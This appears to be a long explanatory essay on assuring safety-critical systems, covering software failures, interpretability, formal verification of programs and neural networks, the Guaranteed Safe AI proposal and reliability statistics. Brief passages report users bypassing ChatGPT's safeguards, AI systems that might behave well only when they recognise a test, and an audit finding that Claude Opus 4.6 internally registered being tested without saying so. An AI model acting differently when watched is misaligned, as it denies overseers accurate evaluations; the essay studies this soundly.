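Margins depend on assumptions that are so natural for physical objects that people rarely state them. A beam that holds ten tonnes also holds nine, because reducing the load does not make a beam more likely to break. One test therefore settles every smaller load of the same kind. A beam's response is also continuous: a slightly heavier load makes it sag slightly more. If engineers know the greatest rate L at which the sag f can grow with the load, then for any two loads x and y,

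|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|.

Engineers can reason beyond the loads they have tried if they know the most that each added tonne can make a beam sag. Suppose a beam sags by 4 millimetres under ten tonnes, each further tonne adds at most half a millimetre, and the building can tolerate 6 millimetres. The beam can then safely carry up to 14 tonnes, provided that the half-millimetre limit still holds at that load.

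Littlewood and Strigini point out that digital systems connect inputs to outputs discontinuously, so engineers cannot use continuity to validate software. Software fails because of a specific and often obscure combination of events, not because some stress became too great. For example, a common way to store a whole number in 16 bits allows values up to 32,767. If a program adds one more, many machines will store −32,768. The program can work perfectly for every value up to the limit and fail on the next without warning. Another program might divide by the difference between its input and 5,000. It would work for 4,999 and 5,001 and fail only at 5,000, so staying well below the largest tested input would not prevent the failure.

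The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996 because of a failure of this kind. Its guidance system reused Ariane 4 software that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into 16 bits. On the Ariane 4 the number had always fitted. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the number became too large, and the guidance computers shut down. The engineers had trusted this code and left it unchanged, but its operating conditions had changed.

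Trained neural networks fall between beams and ordinary programs in this respect. Most compute their internal scores with continuous functions, so a small enough change to an image cannot make the scores jump. But engineers also need L to be small, and for networks it often isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The National Academies report that on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such changes, researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy. Mathematicians can prove limits on how some networks respond to small changes, but those methods do not work for large ones.

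Developers of learned components still rely on smoothness. They cannot collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so, as the National Academies explain, safety depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. The same kind of reasoning works for the beam, but engineers know why a beam behaves smoothly and have measured how smoothly. For a large network, they mostly have to assume smoothness without that knowledge.

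### Near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance requires near-complete understanding, which in effect means that the five premises must hold as nearly as anyone can manage. Testing alone cannot support the claims that certifiers have to accept, so someone must be able to explain why the system has the required property and justify that explanation. They say "near-complete" because some of the work can't be exact. For instance, the search for hazards depends on skill and experience, and even the best methods can miss a hazard.

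Bloomfield and Rushby judge that learned components do not allow the understanding needed to show that a property holds in all circumstances. Engineers would have to know in detail how the component operates, and for most learned components they don't. In 2024 the two acknowledged that researchers had begun to link learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but considered this still well short of what assurance requires.

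Developers lack a complete characterisation of a neural network, even though it satisfies the first two premises better than any bridge does. Its parts are weights that developers can read, and its rules are arithmetic, but nobody has an account of the computation short enough to work out from it what the network will never do.

Better knowledge of the network would not solve every problem either. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering also assumes a responsible human who can take over, well-defined operating conditions and a complete specification before the system enters service. An automatic emergency brake has to act faster than a driver could, so the driver cannot serve as a fallback even if engineers understand every weight. Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards, simpler and better understood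 parts that check or limit what the learned components do.

### The case for assuring learned components directly

Other researchers seek confidence in the learned component itself, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assurance cases for AI ethics, describes earlier work that divided the development of a learned component into five phases: setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Developers gather evidence in each phase and fit it into a standard pattern of argument that the component is safe. For example, they might list the hazards and then show that the training data include enough good-quality examples of each. The National Academies similarly adapt each phase of the conventional engineering process to machine learning.

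Supporters of this approach have a good precedent in the FAA, which relies on development assurance to deal with design mistakes. If a good process can justify confidence in a program that nobody can test exhaustively, a good process for collecting data and training networks might do the same.

Conventional software does not always meet the standard of near-complete understanding. Bloomfield cites a joint initiative by American government agencies, which found that investment in producing software had outstripped investment in understanding it for decades. As a result, operators could not verify the systems they depended on. Engineers can also overestimate what they know. People tend to believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". A fair comparison would therefore set poorly understood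 networks against programs that people often understand less well than they think.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, reports the argument that requiring full understanding before deployment may be impractical and would delay useful applications. Barez, Wu and colleagues think developers should generally be able to deploy AI services that meet rigorous practical thresholds, except in high-stakes domains. That exception presumably covers most systems that regulators certify for safety.

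Development assurance is a weaker precedent than it first appears. A reviewer of flight software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and ask why those lines work. For a learned component, the data take the place of the specification, and the National Academies say that this specification will always be incomplete. A network can also fit its data by relying on irrelevant features. Developers of one system for telling bears from dogs found that it used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a network could score very well if all the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A careful process might have caught this mistake by including images of bears without snow, but only if someone had anticipated that snow could matter.

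Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that direct assurance of perception is good practice but not yet an adequate basis for trusting a system's picture of its surroundings. That seems right for absence claims. Direct assurance is more useful when people need only a modestly low error rate and conditions closely resemble the data.

### How well people understand trained networks

*Mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network, might eventually supply the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby found missing. For years the main obstacle was that individual neurons, the units that make up a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An automated study at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most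 generous measure.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) argues that most neurons were understandable all along and that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

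A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with what a particular neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.

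Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results are a large advance on 2023, but understanding a high percentage of neurons does not justify an equally strong claim that a behaviour is absent. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% are unexplained, between 40,000 and 80,000 poles might contribute to the forbidden behaviour. Even understanding every neuron would not be enough, because behaviour comes from combinations, as it did in the self-driving vehicle that stuttered beside a concrete barrier. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

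Averages can also hide rare exceptions. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a fairly small set of strong activations explains most of what the model usually does. But a claim that the model will never do something must also hold for any rare input on which a weak activation changes the output.

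Researchers have misunderstood even very small networks. Barez and colleagues describe successive attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, exactly defined mathematical tasks similar to adding hours on a clock. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how these networks worked. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. All three explanations came from careful work on tasks whose correct answers were all known.

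Some of the tools are doubtful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistical analysis of the time found brain activity that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Barez and colleagues add that many methods train a simpler network to imitate the original and then study the imitation. The imitation may lack mechanisms that are present in the original. The work on individual neurons avoids this problem because it examines the original network.

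Two leading research groups have stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's main reason is that developers need help now, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and have already attacked real computer systems. A certifier should not expect full understanding soon, although neither decision shows that it is impossible.

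Partial understanding is already useful for finding problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. The researchers used it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. They then checked these findings with other methods.

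If such a tool finds nothing, its users are in much the same position as the building manager whose lift no one has seen move with its doors open. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts state how much of a network they examined. Analysts may report that they found no mechanism for deception among the 10% of connections that most affected the output, but not that the network has none.

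## Proving that a behaviour cannot occur

Formal verification can rule out a behaviour even in a system with far too many states for anyone to check one by one. Suppose a stretch of single railway track has a signal at each end, A and B, and a train may enter only past a green signal. The claim, a safety property, is that A and B are never green at the same time. The designers give the two signals one token to share and set three rules:

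1. A signal may turn green only while it holds the token.
2. A signal may turn red at any time.
3. The token may pass from one signal to the other only while both are red.

Both signals start red, with the token at A. (A real railway would also check that the track is empty before the token passes.)

A proof by *induction* that the signals are never both green has two parts. It shows that the claim is true at the start and that no permitted step can make it false. If both parts hold, the claim stays true however long the signals run. The first part holds because both signals start red, but the second part fails. Suppose A is green and B is not, but B holds the token. The claim is true at that moment, but rule 1 allows B to turn green, which would make it false.

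The railway is still safe, because the signals can never get into that position from their starting one. However, "never both green" doesn't exclude the position, so a proof that assumes nothing else has to allow for it. The solution is to prove something stronger:

a green signal holds the token.

The stronger claim is true at the start because no signal is green. A signal that turns green under rule 1 holds the token, and the other signal has not changed. Turning a signal red under rule 2 can't break the claim, which is only about green signals. Under rule 3, the token moves only when neither signal is green. So no step can make the claim false. Since there is only one token, the two signals can't both hold it, so they can't both be green.

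Computer scientists call a claim like this an *inductive invariant*. The model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each signal has two colours and the token has two possible places. "Never both green" permits six of them, including two from which a single step can turn both signals green. The invariant permits only four, and no step leads out of them. An engineer could draw all eight states, but 30 signals sharing one token have about 32 billion (30 × 2³⁰), and the same three checks cover them all. Finding the invariant can take ingenuity, but a computer can then check it.

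Suppose A's lamp sticks on green. The controller orders it to turn red and records that it has. The token passes to B, B turns green, and drivers at both ends see a green light. The proof is still correct, but "green" in the model refers to the controller's command, while the drivers respond to the lamp. The designers could add the lamps to the model and let the token pass only when sensors show both of them red. If the sensors work, a stuck lamp would then stop the trains instead of letting them collide.

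The proof also assumes that only one token ever exists. If the token is a message on a computer network, the network might deliver it twice. A late copy could then give B the token again after B had passed it back to A.

### What no method can decide

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no method can correctly answer a given question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. It does not rule out proving what a particular program will do, although people sometimes read it that way. Suppose a method could always determine whether a program will ever turn both signals green. You could then take any program P and write a new one that first runs P, with P's outputs disconnected, and turns both signals green if P finishes. The new program turns both signals green exactly when P finishes, so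 the method would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

The theorem rules out a single method that always gives the right answer for all programs. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, as in the signal example, or to build a tool that handles many programs and returns no answer for the rest. The theorem also does not apply to programs with a fixed amount of memory, because they have a finite number of states, although checking every state may take too long to be practical.

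Engineers can also write a program so that its invariant is easy to find, and refuse to use any program without a proof. Rice's theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for someone who has to judge arbitrary software, but much less of one for a designer who can redesign the program.

### Errors in proofs and in models

Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons why a proof that looks correct can still mislead people. First, people make mistakes in proofs, and the programs that produce or check proofs also have faults. Second, even a flawless proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself, as the stuck lamp illustrates.

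They expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs considerably. Until then, an engineer who finds an error in a proof learns almost nothing about how often the product will fail. They considered the mismatch between the model and the world a more fundamental problem. A bridge has a safety margin to cover that mismatch, but software has no clear equivalent. In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

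The philosopher James Fetzer had gone further in 1988, arguing that people can prove things about an algorithm but not about what a physical machine will do when it runs one. He was right that a proof alone cannot establish what the machine will do, but the same limit applies to the warehouse buffer calculation and every other calculation in engineering. This is a good reason to check a proof's assumptions against the world, but the proof is still worth having.

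### Looking for bugs in verified software

Researchers can investigate how much these problems matter in practice by looking for bugs in software that has been proved correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay in agreement even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The protocols, or rules, by which they agree are notoriously hard to implement correctly. All three systems had computer-checked proofs.

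The researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another, and deliberately made the network and disks misbehave. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, disks and users | 11 | A server accepted a duplicate message and overwrote newer data with older data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |
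| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that any program had passed if the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The duplicate message is like the railway token being delivered twice. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that can lose or repeat messages.

One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, which contained code to ensure that it carried out each request only once. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require this guarantee. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not consider it a bug, since their understanding of the requirement did not include the guarantee. So experts could disagree about what the requirement should contain, even though it had been written in mathematics.

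Errors in verification tools can combine, as they did in IronFleet. Its package included incompatible files that made the prover crash, and a separate program treated the resulting output as success. The tools would then have approved a program that asserted something plainly false. None of the tool bugs was in the part that does the logical reasoning.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems, including protocol bugs, and found no protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of those 555 reports, 12 concerned protocols, with at least one from each system. They did not compare total bug counts because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. The protocol comparison is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The code connecting the proved parts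 to everything else was typically a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for developers to test heavily. The researchers built tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, provide a larger test. A mistake in a compiler can put a fault into a correct program. Over three years, researchers tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers saw no sign of one. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested.

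One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation preserves the program's meaning. Csmith exposed six bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage that made it produce wrong instructions without warning. In one case, the compiled program gave the wrong answer when checking whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on the size of a number. Another tool caught the oversized numbers before they did any harm.

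All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. The researchers found none in CompCert's middle stages, which its developers had verified. After the researchers reported the early bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the first stage. The researchers then tested the newest version for six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. Littlewood and Strigini could not point to any software for which proof gave practically complete assurance, but the verified stages of CompCert are a good candidate.

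### What people prove about neural networks

IronFleet and CompCert were easier to prove things about because people had written them with a proof in mind. A trained network offers no designer's argument to formalise and usually has no precise specification. Researchers therefore tend to prove something more modest, which is that small changes to an input do not alter the output. For an image x₀ and a limit ε on the change to each of its colour values, the property is:

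for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

Rice's theorem does not stand in the way, because a typical image network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. The difficulty is the number of cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

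y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the claim. Adding the two maximums overestimates y because one of the terms is always zero. The engineer can get a lower bound on the maximum by considering two cases. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero, so y is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first term is zero, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the claim is proved.

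The leading tools calculate bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. They use sloping bounds that are tighter than the simple ones here. But each unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases, and an image network may have many thousands of units.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results of an annual contest between such tools. The contest is growing. Eight teams took part the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and 11 in 2026. For each problem, a tool has to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) to 138 million. These four sets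 of problems give an idea of the range:

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about its advice over ranges of its five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
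| Labels small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the image leave the label the same | 160 of 200 |
| Generates a road image and estimates the distance to a vehicle in it | 500,000 to 68 million | The estimate matches the requested distance | 20 of 21 |

The collision-avoidance problems show how quickly the tools have improved. When researchers first published them, some took days to settle and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled every one within a time limit of about two minutes per problem. The road images show that the number of inputs that can vary matters as well as network size, because those networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs to vary.

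The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These figures do not measure how reliable networks are in general, because the problem setters often removed easy cases. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and can report that a property holds when its search finds no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers include some problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs, and eventually want every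 tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Even when the system being verified is software, the mathematical model of it may not match how it runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. Ladner and colleagues had to specify one version of one program as the reference for running the networks. Even so, an input very close to the boundary between two labels can receive a different label on a different machine.

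The greater limitation for certification is the properties being proved. A proof of stability around one photograph does not apply to the next photograph. It also does not show that the label is right, since a network can label a bear as a dog across the whole range of permitted changes. Those changes are often tiny. In one set of problems, a camera in a room may move by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Someone certifying a self-driving car needs to know how it handles rain, glare and unfamiliar objects, and nobody can describe those as a small range around each pixel.

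Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Such training is the nearest equivalent to designing a program for proof. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would not change for 66.0% of the test images when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same type trained to tolerate 8 steps, those figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

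### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general, including ones more intelligent than people. The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the railway example, the three rules are the world model, "never both green" is the specification, and the verifier checks the invariant. The guarantee can be absolute or can set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

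They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. They also compare AI with bridges, writing that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers reduced failures using approximate models, tests and generous margins.

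Critics object that a proof about the world needs a model of the world, and that nobody has one for the most serious dangers. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The check ruled out certain design errors but did not prove that the rover would land safely. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

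The critics' strongest example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that the risk of someone using such a machine for harm stays below a set limit. The critics reply that this would require predicting what any new virus would do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell.

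The model can overstate what might happen, as with the warehouse cart, so it need not be as accurate as that reply demands. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of caution where it is feasible. A machine that makes only sequences on a list of known harmless ones would need no simulation of the body. But it would reject most new medicines along with new viruses, and biologists would still have to establish by other means that everything on the list was harmless. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a model can be cautious enough to be trustworthy and still let the system do anything useful.

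A related objection is that the specification must cover everything the behaviour involves. Engineers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, because both motors are in its model. Proving that it will never trigger a fault in somebody else's database would require a model of that database, including the faults that nobody has discovered.

One of the proposal's authors answered several of these points. He argued that physicists already understand the laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has dependable models of its own field. A proof could show that a bridge follows the accepted design rules, and anyone could check it without having to trust the designer. He focused on protecting software, cryptography and computer hardware from attack by AI, and on designing them so that proof is feasible. He did not claim that anyone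 could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely.

That narrower aim is much more plausible, and CompCert supports it. But design rules for bridges work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. One sceptic pointed out that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. The author accepted that current rules would not withstand a powerful adversary and wanted proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. His example was Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. A proof that treats memory cells as independent does not cover this attack, so he wanted models that include the physics of the chip. Even then, a later attack might use something below the level that those models describe.

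Users must also be able to tell that a proof describes the system they are using. They can't inspect a chatbot that runs on a company's computers, so they would have to rely on the company, or someone else with access to those computers, to confirm that it is the system described in the proof.

The critics were less accurate about AI assistance, which they did not expect to make a decisive difference to verification until it was too late to help. AI systems now write long, computer-checked proofs in research mathematics, and Vibecheck came close to winning the verification contest. Proofs are therefore becoming much easier to produce. This helps with the verifier, but it does not settle what should count as harm or show that a world model is complete.

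As of 2026, all three components work together on a small scale. One set of problems in the verification competition concerns controllers for machines whose state can be described by two to six numbers. Each problem includes a network that marks some of the machine's possible states as safe. The tool has to prove or refute that the marked set contains no forbidden states and that the machine, once in the set, never leaves it. This is the railway argument with a learned invariant. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. None of the competition's problems involves a similar proof about a general-purpose AI system.

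Another set, about keeping a small drone stable, uses a network with only 275 parameters. The drone's world model is also a neural network, trained to imitate the equations of flight. A proof therefore covers this learned model, and someone still has to check how closely a real drone follows it.

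## What a record without failures shows

One way to check is to fly the drone. Suppose its makers ignore the design, fly it for 1,000 hours in the conditions customers will meet, and see no crash. They have a *failure-free record*, a period of testing or service in which nobody saw the failure of interest. Because they ignored the design, they can base their forecast for the next 1,000 hours only on this record and on what they believed before the test.

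### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what such a record is worth to someone who knows nothing else. They assume that failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour that nobody knows. A system with that rate gets through t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, they treat every possible rate as equally likely before the test. A clean record makes high rates less plausible, so after t₀ hours without a failure each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over those weights, for all rates from zero upwards, gives

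P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the drone has an even chance of completing another 1,000. Its chance of completing another 10,000 is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 9%.

Treating every failure rate as equally likely is an odd way to express ignorance, since it gives enormous weight to drones that would crash within seconds. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this was unrealistic and asked instead what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One such belief gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before any testing. The test raises this to 50%, so the engineer had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

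With classical statistics, the drone's makers can avoid prior beliefs by calculating how high the crash rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. At rate λ, the probability of n clean hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 clean hours, the makers can claim with 95% confidence that their drone crashes less than once in 333 hours. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, although an observer who began with Littlewood and Strigini's equal weights would arrive at the same figure.

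Either way, a record without failures cannot practically show that a system meets the aviation target. One aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, and a billion hours without failure would give only an even chance of another billion. Supporting the classical claim that the rate is below one failure per billion hours would take three times as long.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 by a different argument. They calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take about 114,000 years with ten copies running continuously, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

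Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely, because testers can run through a lifetime of rare events quickly. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second. If a system instead receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They warned that these figures are optimistic because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one.

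Computers have become much faster since then, which makes very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepts that this has shifted the limits, but adds that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted. It also corrects readers who thought the two had set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

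### Testing and repairing

Developers rarely leave a faulty system alone. They test it until it fails, repair the fault and continue, so they might hope that reliability improves quickly enough to make up for the short test. Littlewood and Strigini looked at failure data from a command and control system and used a statistical model to estimate its reliability after each batch of repairs:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
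|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that show up often first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing each one improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

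Butler and Finelli extended this reasoning to the aviation target. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers removed bugs one at a time from six programs, and extrapolated a trend for each program. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to under 0.1% with six removed. On the fitted trend, it would meet the target after 23 removals, but finding the twenty-third bug would take 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years for their last bug. A straight line through six points is unreliable so far beyond the data, but assuming that progress continues at the same pace favours the method.

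It also assumes that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the original. In their view, testing can give confidence in a repair only if the repaired system runs for a long time without failing.

### Adding a belief about fault-freeness

The calculations so far assume that the system will eventually fail. But a program may have no design fault that could cause the failure of interest, a property called *fault-freeness*. If so, it will never fail in that way. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, observe that people who build or approve life-critical software mostly think in these terms. They see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous fault remains, and rarely as lowering a failure rate.

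The difference matters most for systems with long service lives. Bertolino and Strigini compare three, and ask in each case how likely it is that no copy ever fails:

- A nuclear plant's protection system might face 60 demands in 30 years. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, it has a 94% chance of handling them all.
- A type of airliner might make 3.6 million flights. Even a rate of one in ten million flights leaves only a 70% chance that none of them fails.
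- A million cars might make three billion trips. At one failure in a billion trips, the chance of none is 5%.

Demonstrating a tiny failure rate for the airliner would take more test flights than anyone could run, and would still give too little assurance. If engineers could instead justify a 90% probability that the equipment is fault-free, the chance of no failure over any number of flights would be at least 90%.

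A failure-free record can raise that figure. Let p be the probability that the system is fault-free, and suppose that nobody knows how often it would fail if it did have a fault. Write x for the chance that a faulty system would have survived the n hours of the record. Its chance of surviving those hours and m more is then x^(1+m/n). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system survives m more hours, given n clean ones, is

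(p + (1 − p)x^(1+m/n)) / (p + (1 − p)x).

The numerator is the chance of surviving both periods, and the denominator is the chance of surviving the first. Since nobody knows x, a cautious engineer uses whichever value between 0 and 1 makes the fraction smallest. This is a simple case of *conservative Bayesian inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the engineer has to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details of that choice can decide the result. In the conservative version, the engineer states only the beliefs that evidence can support, considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with them, and reports the worst conclusion any of them yields. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a general version and credit this case to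 Strigini and Povyakalo.

The first row below uses Littlewood and Strigini's equal weights. The others give the lowest chance of survival that the formula allows:

| Belief before the test | As long again (m = n) | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| p = 0.5 | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| p = 0.9 | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| p = 0.95 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
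| p = 0.99 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The worst value of x is in the middle. A drone that crashed every few hours would not have survived the test, and one that crashed once in a million hours would probably survive the next period too. With p = 0.95 and 1,000 clean hours, the worst case for the next 1,000 hours is a drone that crashes about once in 1,400 hours, since it had a roughly even chance of passing the test.

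The table also shows that the record adds little to long forecasts. With p = 0.95, the engineer could have promised a 95% chance of survival over any period without flying the drone. The 1,000 clean hours raise this to 98.7% for the next 1,000 hours but only to 95.3% for the next 100,000. In the worst case, a clean record is no evidence that the drone is fault-free, because any fault it has might be too rare to have shown up.

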